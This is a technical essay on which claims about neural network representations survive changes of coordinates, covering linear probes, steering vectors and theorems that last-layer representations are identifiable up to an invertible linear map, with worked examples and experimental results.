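# Levels of Indeterminacy in Neural Representations and the Interpretive Claims Each Allows

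## Representations, changes of coordinates and the test for a meaningful claim

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. The *representation* at a layer is the function that maps each input to its list of d activations, and a *neuron* is one position in that list. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, arranges the same information in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, much research studies the *residual stream*, the vector passed from layer to layer, which each layer reads from and adds to.

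Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Much of their work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that this idea is convenient because a researcher can detect the concept by projecting activations onto the direction, and change it by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations.

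The two main tools are linear probes and steering. A *linear probe* is a small linear classifier or regression. The researcher freezes the network, collects its activations on labelled examples (true and false sentences, say), and fits a weight vector w so that wᵀh predicts the label from the activation h. Researchers keep the probe small because a large one could learn the task by itself and would then reveal little about the network. *Steering* changes the network's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. A common method is to average the activations over one set of prompts, subtract the average over a contrasting set, and add the difference to the residual stream.

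Both tools produce lists of numbers in the network's own coordinates, which are partly arbitrary. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, we can replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. Since WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, the network still gives the same output for every input, even though the activations have new coordinates. This change of coordinates, together with the compensating change in the weights, is called a *reparametrization*.

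Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such a change of coordinates to the last hidden layer of two small trained image classifiers. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations (the cosine of the angle between them, a standard measure of how similarly a network treats two inputs) changed by an average of 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in one for small photographs. The ten nearest neighbours of each input also changed, with a mean overlap score of 0.72 in both networks, which corresponds to keeping about eight neighbours in ten. The sizes of these shifts depend on the matrices Cain chose, whereas the predictions stay the same regardless of that choice.

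The claim "the network treats these two images as similar" can be true in one set of coordinates and false in another, even though the network computes the same function in both. Whether a claim's truth depends on the coordinates in this way depends on the claim and on which changes of coordinates are allowed.

### Four classes of maps

Four classes of maps cover most of the cases in the literature. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three of them with an electrical circuit. The table uses the same example and adds a row for the fourth class, orthogonal maps. A resistor has temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V, and four neurons represent these quantities after some map has acted on them.

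| Class | What it does to h | Circuit example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General linear maps, GL(d) | Ah, with A any invertible matrix | every neuron mixes all four quantities |
| Orthogonal maps, O(d) | Qh, with QᵀQ = I: a rotation or reflection | ((T − R)/√2, (T + R)/√2, I, V) |
| Permutation with scaling | PDh, with P reordering coordinates and D multiplying each by its own nonzero number | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) |
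| Elementwise nonlinear maps | reorders coordinates and passes each through its own invertible function | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) |

Elementwise nonlinear maps come mainly from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the causal variables behind a dataset. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* that a common goal in the field is a representation in which each coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable.

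Joshi and colleagues also let a linear map add a fixed vector to every activation, which makes it an *affine* map. The linear part causes nearly all the difficulties in interpretation, so the fixed vector appears below only where it matters.

Every matrix in O(d) is invertible, and so is every permutation with scaling, so both classes lie inside GL(d). Neither contains the other, because a rotation by 45 degrees mixes coordinates, which no permutation with scaling does, and doubling a single coordinate changes lengths, which no orthogonal map does. A permutation with scaling PD is orthogonal exactly when (PD)ᵀPD = D² is the identity, which means every diagonal entry of D is 1 or −1. The two classes therefore overlap in the *signed permutations*, the maps that reorder coordinates and flip some signs.

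The classes do not form a single nested sequence, because neither the elementwise nonlinear maps nor GL(d) contains the other. Tanh is elementwise but not linear, and a rotation is in GL(d) but mixes coordinates. The two classes share only permutation with scaling. The elementwise class contains these maps because multiplying by a nonzero number is invertible, and any linear map in that class has only one nonzero entry in each row and column of its matrix.

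### The test

The question of which statements still hold after a change of numbering is much older than neural networks. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. The committee debated for seven years without agreeing. In response, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the transformations under which they still serve their purpose (*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, 1946).

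The numbers on football players' shirts form a nominal scale, so any one-to-one substitution of new numbers works equally well. The hardness of minerals is ordinal, so any increasing function can be applied to the values. Temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit is an interval scale, which permits changes of the form x′ = ax + b. Length is a ratio scale, which permits only a change of unit, x′ = ax. A statistic suits a scale if it is invariant under that scale's transformations. For example, any order-preserving change keeps the same item at the median of a distribution, but generally not at the mean.

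Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a definition that covers whole statements. A numerical statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays constant under every admissible transformation of the scale. For example, the claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's is true if the readings are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. In Centigrade, the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15, so the claim is false. The ratio changes because the two scales put zero at different temperatures.

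The ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Fahrenheit and Centigrade, because subtracting temperatures cancels the scale's zero point and dividing the differences cancels its unit. For example, if three days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the rises are 19 and 20 degrees, and their ratio is 0.95. In Centigrade the rises are about 10.56 and 11.11 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95.

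To tell whether a claim is meaningful, one has to check the whole statement. Suppes and Zinnes show that no list of forbidden operations, such as "never add temperatures", works instead. Comparing the mean temperatures of January and February involves addition, and the result is the same on both scales. "The sum of Monday's and Tuesday's maxima exceeds Wednesday's" also involves addition, but it can be true on one scale and false on the other.

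For networks, **a claim about a representation is meaningful at a level if its truth does not change under any map of that level**, where a level is one of the classes above. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a stricter, two-part version of this test. The procedure that extracts an object, such as a direction, must be *equivariant*, meaning that its result changes exactly as the coordinates do. The property then asserted of the object must be *invariant*, meaning that the change of coordinates does not affect it. Checking the parts separately is useful because researchers often reuse the extracted direction for something else.

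A claim that passes under GL(d) also passes under O(d) and under permutation with scaling, because GL(d) contains both groups. A claim that passes under either smaller group can still fail under GL(d), and one that passes under GL(d) can fail under elementwise nonlinear maps. Stevens's four scales form a single sequence in which each group of transformations lies inside the one before. The levels here branch, so a claim about angles can pass under O(d) but fail under permutation with scaling, while a claim about single neurons can pass under permutation with scaling but fail under O(d).

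The test also implies that if a method gives the same result under every map in a class, it cannot support a claim whose truth changes under some of those maps. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this to methods that find a low-dimensional subspace related to some behaviour. The projection onto a plane is the same whichever two axes describe the plane, so a method that finds only the plane gives no grounds for attaching a meaning to either axis.

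Failing the test can have practical consequences. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a procedure that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. One step, column-permutation parallel analysis, sets how many principal components (directions of greatest variance) of the activations to keep. It shuffles each neuron's values separately across the words of the passage, recomputes the variances, and keeps the leading components whose variances exceed those of their shuffled counterparts.

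Even with two neurons, rotating the coordinates can change how many components the procedure keeps. Suppose each neuron has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The variances along the principal directions are then 1.5 and 0.5. Shuffling removes the covariance, on average, and leaves variances of 1 and 1. The procedure keeps one component because 1.5 exceeds 1. If we first rotate the coordinates so that the axes lie along the principal directions, the principal variances are still 1.5 and 0.5, but there is no covariance for shuffling to remove. The shuffled variances are therefore also 1.5 and 0.5 on average, and the procedure keeps no components. (This ignores sampling noise, which the real procedure handles with a threshold.)

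Karasan found the same thing in five real language models. In a control that isolated this mechanism, rotating the coordinates changed the component count for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, even though the principal variances stayed the same. In the full procedure, rotation flipped the final verdict about the evidence at a median rate of 0.26. Rerunning the procedure in the original coordinates with new random shuffles flipped none of 1,200 verdicts, so randomness in the shuffling does not explain the effect.

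### Two kinds of vector, two transformation rules

Software stores both a steering vector and a probe's weights as d numbers, but the two transform differently under a change of coordinates, as a few lines of algebra show.

Let every activation change from h to h′ = Ah. The difference between two activations becomes Ah₁ − Ah₂ = A(h₁ − h₂), and a difference between averages changes the same way. So an *activation vector*, which is a point or a difference of points in activation space, changes from v to Av. If the map also adds a fixed vector t to every activation, t cancels in the subtraction, so differences still change from v to Av.

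A *readout vector* does its work through a dot product. A probe with weights w gives the score wᵀh, and the sensible requirement is that the probe's counterpart w′ gives the same score to the same input:

w′ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀh for every h.

This holds for every h only if w′ᵀA = wᵀ. Taking transposes gives Aᵀw′ = w, so w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, usually written A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. If the change of coordinates also adds a fixed shift t, the probe's constant term b becomes b − w′ᵀt. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) states the general principle for probes of any shape, which is to undo the change of coordinates and then apply the old probe, so that the scores stay the same.

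The rest of the discussion uses an example with two neurons. Two factors have the activation vectors a = (1,0) and b = (0,1), so an input with 3 units of the first factor and 2 of the second has the activation (3,2). The change of coordinates is the shear A = [[1,1],[0,1]], which adds the second coordinate to the first. Its inverse transpose is [[1,0],[−1,1]].

| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
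| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation vector of a | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Activation vector of b | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | 0.71 |
| Readout vector for a | (1,0) | (1,−1) |
| Readout vector for b | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| An input with 3 of a and 2 of b | (3,2) | (5,2) |
| Scores from the two readouts | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

The two factors were at right angles and are now 45 degrees apart, but the transported readouts still return 3 and 2. Under general linear maps, then, "the two factors are orthogonal" fails the test, and "a linear probe can recover both factors" passes. The activation vector of a did not change, but its readout vector did, because a readout for a must give zero on b, and b changed. The new readout, (1,−1), has dot product 1 − 1 = 0 with the new b. In the old coordinates, (1,0) was both the activation vector of a and its readout. Using (1,0) as the readout for a in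 the new coordinates would give 5 instead of 3.

Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only formula that turns readout vectors into activation vectors and transforms correctly under GL(d) is the trivial one that always returns zero. For linear formulas, this can be seen from a change of coordinates that doubles activation vectors and therefore halves readout vectors. A linear formula would return half its old output, but an activation vector has to double, so the output must be zero. Under orthogonal maps, the two kinds of vector transform in the same way, because QᵀQ = I makes the inverse transpose of Q equal to Q. Treating a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore assumes, usually implicitly, that the only allowed changes of coordinates are rotations and reflections.

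Language models have both kinds of vector at their output. The final layer produces an activation for the context, and the model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by the dot product of that activation with the token's readout vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the readout vectors by any invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose leaves the model's probabilities exactly the same. Subtracting a fixed vector from all the readout vectors first doesn't change the probabilities either, because it shifts every token's score in a given context by the same amount, and the step that turns scores into probabilities cancels that shift.

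### One network rewritten, or two networks trained

So far, a researcher has rewritten one network using a matrix they chose, and the outputs match the original's up to rounding error. When two networks start from different random weights and learn separately, their outputs agree only roughly, and nobody knows what map takes one representation to the other, or whether a simple one exists.

Lee and Kondor connect the two cases with a thought experiment in which two language models give identical outputs on every input. Any property that shows in one model's behaviour also shows in the other's, so an ideal probe for one should have a counterpart in the other, even if the models differ internally. At the last layer, identical outputs force the two representations to match up to an invertible linear map, under conditions that the next section explains. This is not guaranteed in general for earlier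 layers. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations.

Real pairs of networks match only approximately. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, took two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and searched for the best map from one representation to the other. The average remaining distance, as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space, was 0.219 with permutations, 0.150 with rigid maps (rotations, reflections and shifts, here with one overall scale factor) and 0.131 with linear maps. For two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. The decrease is expected, since a larger class of maps nearly always fits better, but the sizes of the errors are more informative. Reordering neurons leaves a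 large mismatch, rigid maps remove much of it, and no fitted map brings the error near zero in either pair.

A claim about what a network computes must at least hold under exact reparametrization, meaning any map the architecture allows that rewrites the network without changing its outputs. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim that changes under such a map is not about the function the network computes. Architectures vary a good deal in how many of these maps they allow. The shear above works where the next step is linear, but an activation function that acts on each neuron separately blocks most such maps.

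One objection is that training returns one particular set of weights, so the angles in that network are facts about it, whatever equivalent versions could be written down. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they attribute such angles to the network together with the procedure that trained it, and they hold that any more general claim requires showing that the angles recur across random seeds and training runs. Suppes and Zinnes remarked that if the choice of the Fahrenheit scale were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish it from Centigrade. They thought this absurd for weather, but the equivalent is a serious possibility for networks. Reparametrization proves that the function does not determine the coordinates, but training may well produce some coordinates more often than others that would compute the same function. Klabunde and colleagues report that Kornblith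 and co-workers argued against treating all linear maps as equivalent for this reason, since the training of neural networks is not invariant to them.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of true factors

Agreement between repeated training runs does not by itself show that they have found something real in the data. Nelson and colleagues define these two properties separately. A representation is *statistically identifiable* up to a class of maps if, for any two solutions f and f′ that minimize the training loss, some map h in the class makes f equal to h∘f′ (f′ followed by h). It is *structurally identifiable* up to the class if, for every such solution f, some map h in the class makes h∘f equal to u, the true factors that generated the data. Both definitions also have an approximate form that tolerates an error of at most ε.

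A neuron that appears in every training run does not necessarily track a single factor, as the running example shows. Let the true factors have strengths x₁ and x₂, and suppose that every run ends up with the sheared coordinates (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The runs agree neuron by neuron, which is the strongest form of statistical identifiability, yet the first neuron always encodes a mixture of the two factors. The runs have recovered the true factors up to general linear maps, because the inverse of A turns the sheared coordinates back into (x₁, x₂). They have not recovered them up to permutation and scaling, because reordering and rescaling the neurons cannot separate the sum.

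Conversely, at least in the exact case, if every run matches the true factors up to some map in the class, then any two runs match each other up to a map in the class. We can map the first run to the factors, and then the factors to the second run. The combined map is also in the class because the classes here are groups, which contain the inverses and compositions of their own maps.

Structural identifiability also assumes that there is one correct list of factors, which nobody can check from inside the network. In the circuit, temperature (T) fixes resistance (R) through the properties of the material, and voltage (V) is current (I) times resistance, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A network that recovers T, R, I and V and one that recovers only T and I have both found the true factors, but at different levels of description. As Joshi and colleagues note, the right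 list depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

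## Why prediction fixes a representation only up to an invertible linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved for a large family of models that if two models make identical predictions, their last-layer representations match up to an invertible linear map. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, as does showing that nothing stronger follows from the predictions alone. The result requires the two models' predictions to agree exactly, and those of separately trained models almost never do. When the predictions agree only closely, the representations can still be very different.

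### The model family

Let x be an input, such as an image or the text so far, and let y be one of K possible answers, such as a class or the next token. A model in the family has two parts. The function f sends x to a list of d activations, and the function g gives each answer a readout vector, also of length d. The score of an answer (its logit) is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

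p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all K answers y′.

In an image classifier, f is the network up to its last hidden layer, and the readout vectors are the weights of the final layer, one vector per class. If the final layer also adds a constant to each class's score, we can append a 1 to f(x) and the constant to g(y). In the language model GPT-2, f is the transformer up to its last hidden layer, and g looks up a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary.

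Roeder and colleagues list several other members of this family, including BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, and contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to pick the image patch that belongs with a given patch from among distractors. In contrastive predictive coding, the answers are patches, and g can be a neural network instead of a lookup table. Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, falls outside the family because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

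In every case f(x) is the vector that the model multiplies by the readout vectors, and the theorem concerns only that layer.

### The proof

Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same d and the same K answers, and p(y|x) = p′(y|x) for every x and y. Their networks may differ in depth and architecture.

Pick a reference answer y₀ and any other answer y. Since the probabilities are equal, so are their ratios p(y|x)/p(y₀|x). The sum in the denominator of the softmax is the same for y and y₀, so it cancels, and each ratio is just exp(f(x)·g(y)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀)). Taking logarithms gives

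f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every x.

This is one linear equation between the two representations. To pin down d coordinates we need d of them, so take d further answers y₁, …, y_d. Let L be the d × d matrix whose columns are the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the same matrix for the second model. The d equations are then

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

If L and L′ are both invertible, we can solve for f′:

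f′(x) = Af(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A contains only readout vectors, so it is the same for every input. Both f and f′ may be highly nonlinear functions of x, but the relation between them is linear.

Roeder and colleagues assume that both matrices are invertible. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) assumes this for only one of the models, and also that this model's activations span all d dimensions. If L is invertible, then f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). If (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ had rank below d, the activations f(x) would lie in a smaller subspace. Since they span all d dimensions, the matrix has full rank, and L′ is also invertible.

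The readout vectors follow. Substituting f′(x) = Af(x) into the equation for a single answer gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f(x)·Aᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Because the activations span the space, the vectors they multiply must be equal, so g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)). Rearranging gives g′(y) = A⁻ᵀg(y) + b, with the same vector b for every answer. This is the inverse-transpose rule for readout vectors again, but here it follows from equal predictions rather than from a chosen change of coordinates. Roeder and colleagues state their result for g without the shift b, but it should be included because adding one fixed vector to every readout vector changes no probability.

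We can check this with the shear A = [[1,1],[0,1]] from the two-neuron example. Suppose two models score the same three answers. The readout vectors are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in the first model and (0,0), (1,−1) and (0,1) in the second. If both models give an input the scores 0, 3 and 2, the first model's activation must be (3,2). In the second model, the first coordinate minus the second must be 3 and the second must be 2, so the activation is (5,2), which is A applied to (3,2).

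### Why nothing stronger follows

Conversely, the reparametrization of a language model's output described earlier works for every model in the family. For any invertible A, replacing f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg leaves each score the same, because (Af(x))ᵀ(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀg(y). Every matrix in GL(d) therefore occurs as the map between two models with identical predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states that, given the spanning conditions, two models have the same probabilities if and only if such a matrix connects them.

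The probabilities contain no information that separates f from Af, so interpreting angles or single neurons at the last layer requires a further assumption. The architecture might provide one, because the theorem treats f and g as arbitrary functions, whereas the operation just before the readout in a real network may be unable to produce Af for every A.

A link between f and g can also reduce this freedom. Roeder and colleagues include a loss from metric learning, where a network learns to place examples of the same group close together and the same function serves as both f and g. Suppose two such models agree exactly and the differences between their activations span the space. The shared function then has to change by A in one role and by A⁻ᵀ (plus b) in the other. Both hold only if b = 0 and A = A⁻ᵀ, which means AᵀA = I. The two models can therefore differ only by rotations and reflections,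 rather than by any invertible map.

The proof does not involve the true factors behind a dataset, so it establishes statistical but not structural identifiability. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) also assumes a model of how the data arose and proves that, under that assumption, a classifier recovers the true factors, again up to a linear map.

### The diversity condition

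Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of d independent readout differences the *diversity condition*. K answers give at most K − 1 independent differences, so the condition requires K ≥ d + 1. Language models easily exceed this minimum. For example, GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has d = 768. A ten-class image classifier with 512 activations in its last layer cannot satisfy the condition, because it has at most nine independent differences.

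Having enough answers is not sufficient, because the readout vectors could still lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder and colleagues argue that this is a minor concern, since randomly initialized vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero. That rules out exact dependence at the start of training, but training can still leave a direction that the readouts barely use, which matters when the two models agree only approximately.

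Without diversity, two models can make identical predictions even when no linear or elementwise map connects their representations. For example, let d = 2 and K = 2, with readout vectors (0,0) and (1,0). The probabilities then depend only on the first activation. A second model could keep the first activation and replace the second activation with its cube, with the square of the first activation, or with the number of vowels in the input, and its predictions would be the same.

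Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case in *All or None*. The readout differences span one subspace and the activations span another, and together these subspaces determine the effective part of an activation, which is the part that can affect the probabilities. Two models have the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the effective parts of their activations and readouts while preserving the dot products. Any component outside the effective parts can vary freely. In the ten-class classifier, predictions determine at most nine dimensions, leaving at least 503 free.

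Their theorem also allows the two models to have different values of d, which the original proof does not. The effective part must still have the same dimension in both models, however wide their layers are.

### The experiments of 2020

Roeder and colleagues used *canonical correlation analysis* to test whether the representations of trained networks are approximately related by an invertible linear map. Given two networks' activations on the same inputs, the method finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate as strongly as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map takes one set of activations to the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

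Their most controlled test was a simulation built to satisfy every assumption. They sampled points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, assigned them radially to 18 classes, and added 20 input dimensions of random noise. They then fitted a network with a two-dimensional representation to this problem and used its predictions as the true labels, so that another network with the same architecture could in principle reproduce them exactly. Two networks with this architecture, trained on those labels from different random weights, reached the maximum mean correlation after about 4,000 training steps.

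The second test used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The networks had to match the top part of an image to the correct bottom part, with d = 64. The linear similarity between separately trained networks rose during training, with more data, and as the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192.

Finally, they compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, at the last layer and three earlier ones. They first reduced each representation to its leading 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, because noisy low-variance directions can produce spurious correlations. The last layers were much more alike across models than the earlier ones.

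The simulation is good evidence that training can produce the linear relation when the assumptions hold. The GPT-2 result fits the theorem but is only a weak test of it. The four models differ in width and in their predictions, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. Layers close to a shared training objective might also well resemble each other more for reasons other than the theorem.

### Close predictions, different representations

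The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the usual measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's. For one input, it is the sum over answers of p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)). Averaging over inputs gives a single number, which is zero only if the predictions are the same. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even an arbitrarily small KL divergence does not guarantee that the two models' representations are nearly linear images of each other.

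Their construction changes which answers are neighbours. In a small version with d = 2 and four classes, all images of a class have the activation shown in the table, and the class's readout vector is that activation multiplied by a positive number ρ.

| Class | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Dog | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| Car | (−1,0) | (0,−1) |
| Ship | (0,−1) | (−1,0) |

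A linear map from the first model to the second would have to keep (1,0) and (0,1) where they are. The only such map is the identity, which also keeps (−1,0) in place, but the car images move from (−1,0) to (0,−1). So no linear map works. A lack of diversity doesn't explain this, since the readout differences span the plane.

For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" the score ρ and "dog" the score 0. The first model gives "car" −ρ and "ship" 0, and the second swaps these two scores. The models therefore differ only in which wrong class gets the lowest score. The same pattern holds for the other classes, so the average KL divergence between the models is ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)). Raising ρ from 3 to 10 reduces this from 0.13 to 0.0005 without changing the activations. At ρ = 10, both models give the right class a probability above 99.9 percent.

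Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more thorough rearrangement. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the activations never exceeded 0.001. Their corollary for ordinary training is that if each input in a dataset has one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss even though no linear map connects their representations.

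The proof of the linear relation used the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, whereas KL divergence weights each such logarithm by the token's probability. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁴ and another gives it 10⁻⁸, the log ratio changes by 9.2, which can mean a large difference in the activations, but the token adds less than 0.001 to the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues point out that a construction does not show that training ever produces such pairs. They did find something similar in practice when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two activations in the last layer. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

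This pair shows that equally good models can have different representations. It is a poor example of small KL divergence, though, because the divergence between the two models was about 1.1 in each direction. For comparison, a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a divergence of 2.3 from one that is certain of the answer. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also allows many more bad arrangements of the clusters than a realistic layer would.

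### Distances that do control the representation

Since the proof runs on log ratios, a distance that compares log probabilities directly should do better. The one that Nielsen and colleagues defined in 2025, the *log-likelihood variance distance*, works roughly as follows. For each answer, rescale its log probability by how much its log ratio to a reference answer varies across inputs. Subtract the same quantity for the other model, and measure how much the difference varies across inputs. The distance is the largest such value, taken over the answers and also with the roles of inputs and answers exchanged. (Two further terms, with a tiny weight, compare the rescaling factors and make the result a true metric.)

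They proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε. The dissimilarity is computed by comparing Lᵀf(x) with L′ᵀf′(x), the two sides of the equation in the proof, along with the corresponding products for the readout vectors. It ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d). For d = 2 this threshold is 0.25, and the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was 1.55. For d = 768 the threshold is 0.00065.

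The distance is more useful as a measurement than the bound suggests. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units on a two-dimensional classification task, using twenty random seeds per width, and kept those that exceeded 90 percent accuracy. In the wider networks, the distance and the dissimilarity were smaller and varied less from pair to pair. The two were also correlated well outside the range where the theorem gives a guarantee.

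The 2026 paper replaces this distance with a simpler one, the *logit distance* D. It is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of scores, after shifting the readout vectors to sum to zero. The mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − D²/(dμ), where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's scores. A small μ means some direction of the representation barely affects the scores. The bound is then weak, so a near failure of diversity is almost as bad as an actual one. In the four-class example, D equals ρ√2, so it grows with the scores while the KL divergence approaches zero.

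KL divergence limits the logit distance if no answer's probability falls below some floor τ. In that case, D² is at most (4 log²τ / τ) times the KL divergence. But τ cannot exceed 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, so with GPT-2's 50,000 tokens the factor is at least 23 million. To guarantee a D² below 1, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show that this dependence on τ is close to the best possible.

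They then tested the difference on *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. One dataset had synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 labelled attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher learned both classes and attributes with d = 10. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs. The experimenters then trained linear probes to read the attribute from each network's activations. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

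| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy (probe) | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student that matched probabilities was the best at naming birds, but a probe could read the attributes from it barely better than the chance level of 0.03. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where the mean correlation was 0.52 for students that matched probabilities and about 0.77 for students trained on scores.

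On the bird pictures, the students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimize it. Some of the gap may therefore come from the KL-trained students' worse fit, rather than from the low weight that KL divergence gives to unlikely answers. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models, which have far more unlikely answers.

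### What this means for trained models

Marconato and colleagues give reasons why two separately trained models would not make exactly the same predictions even with unlimited training. A fixed d limits which distributions a model can express. A softmax also gives every token a positive probability, so a model cannot assign zero probability to sequences that never occur in real text. It can approach zero only by pushing scores ever further apart, which sends ρ to infinity, the limit in which a small KL divergence guarantees least about the representation.

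Replacing f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg leaves predictions exactly unchanged for every model in the family, whether it is trained well or badly. The other half of the theorem, that two models differ by at most an invertible linear map, holds only when their predictions agree exactly. We have to measure how close two actual models come to this, and a similar loss is weak evidence for it.

Trained networks often resemble each other more than these bounds require. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the early phase of training may be one cause, but nobody has a full explanation.

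This argument applies only to the last layer, because the proof depends on the score being a dot product with f(x). Nonlinear operations separate earlier layers from the output, so equal outputs no longer give linear equations in those layers' activations, and two models with identical predictions can have activations there that are not related by a linear map. The same problem affects the final residual stream in a typical transformer, because a normalization step comes between it and the readout. Any result for intermediate layers needs further assumptions.

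## What general linear maps preserve: linear probes, subspaces and parallel directions

Under the diversity condition, if two models make identical predictions, their last-layer representations are related by an invertible matrix A. Many claims about the layer hold for any such A, including most of what researchers want to learn from linear probes.

### What every invertible matrix leaves alone

The transported probe A⁻ᵀw gives every input the same score as the original probe w, so it makes the same mistakes on both training data and new data. Since A has an inverse, every linear probe on either layer has such a counterpart on the other, and the best accuracy a linear probe can reach is the same in both layers. The claim "No linear probe can read this property" therefore also passes the test.

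Subspaces keep their dimension because A sends linearly independent vectors to linearly independent vectors. The dimension of the intersection of two subspaces also stays the same, because a vector lies in both subspaces exactly when its image lies in both images. Under GL(d), it is therefore meaningful to claim that two three-dimensional concept subspaces share a single line, but not that they are perpendicular.

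If one difference between activations is β times another, u = βv, then Au = βAv. Parallel differences therefore stay parallel, and the ratio of their lengths stays the same. The shear from the two-neuron example sends (0,1) and (0,2) to (1,1) and (2,2), and the second vector is still twice as long as the first. But the shear also makes (0,1) longer than (1,0), which had the same length before. We can therefore say that one change is twice another along the same direction, but we have no common unit for comparing changes along different directions.

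| Quantity | Effect of an arbitrary invertible matrix |
| --- | --- |
| Best possible accuracy of a linear probe | Stays the same |
| Dimension of a subspace, or of an intersection | Stays the same |
| Whether two differences are parallel | Stays the same |
| Ratio of lengths along one line | Stays the same |
| Ratio of lengths along different lines | Can become any positive number |
| Angle between two non-parallel directions | Can become any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees |
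| Neuron whose axis a concept's direction lies along | Can become any neuron, or none |
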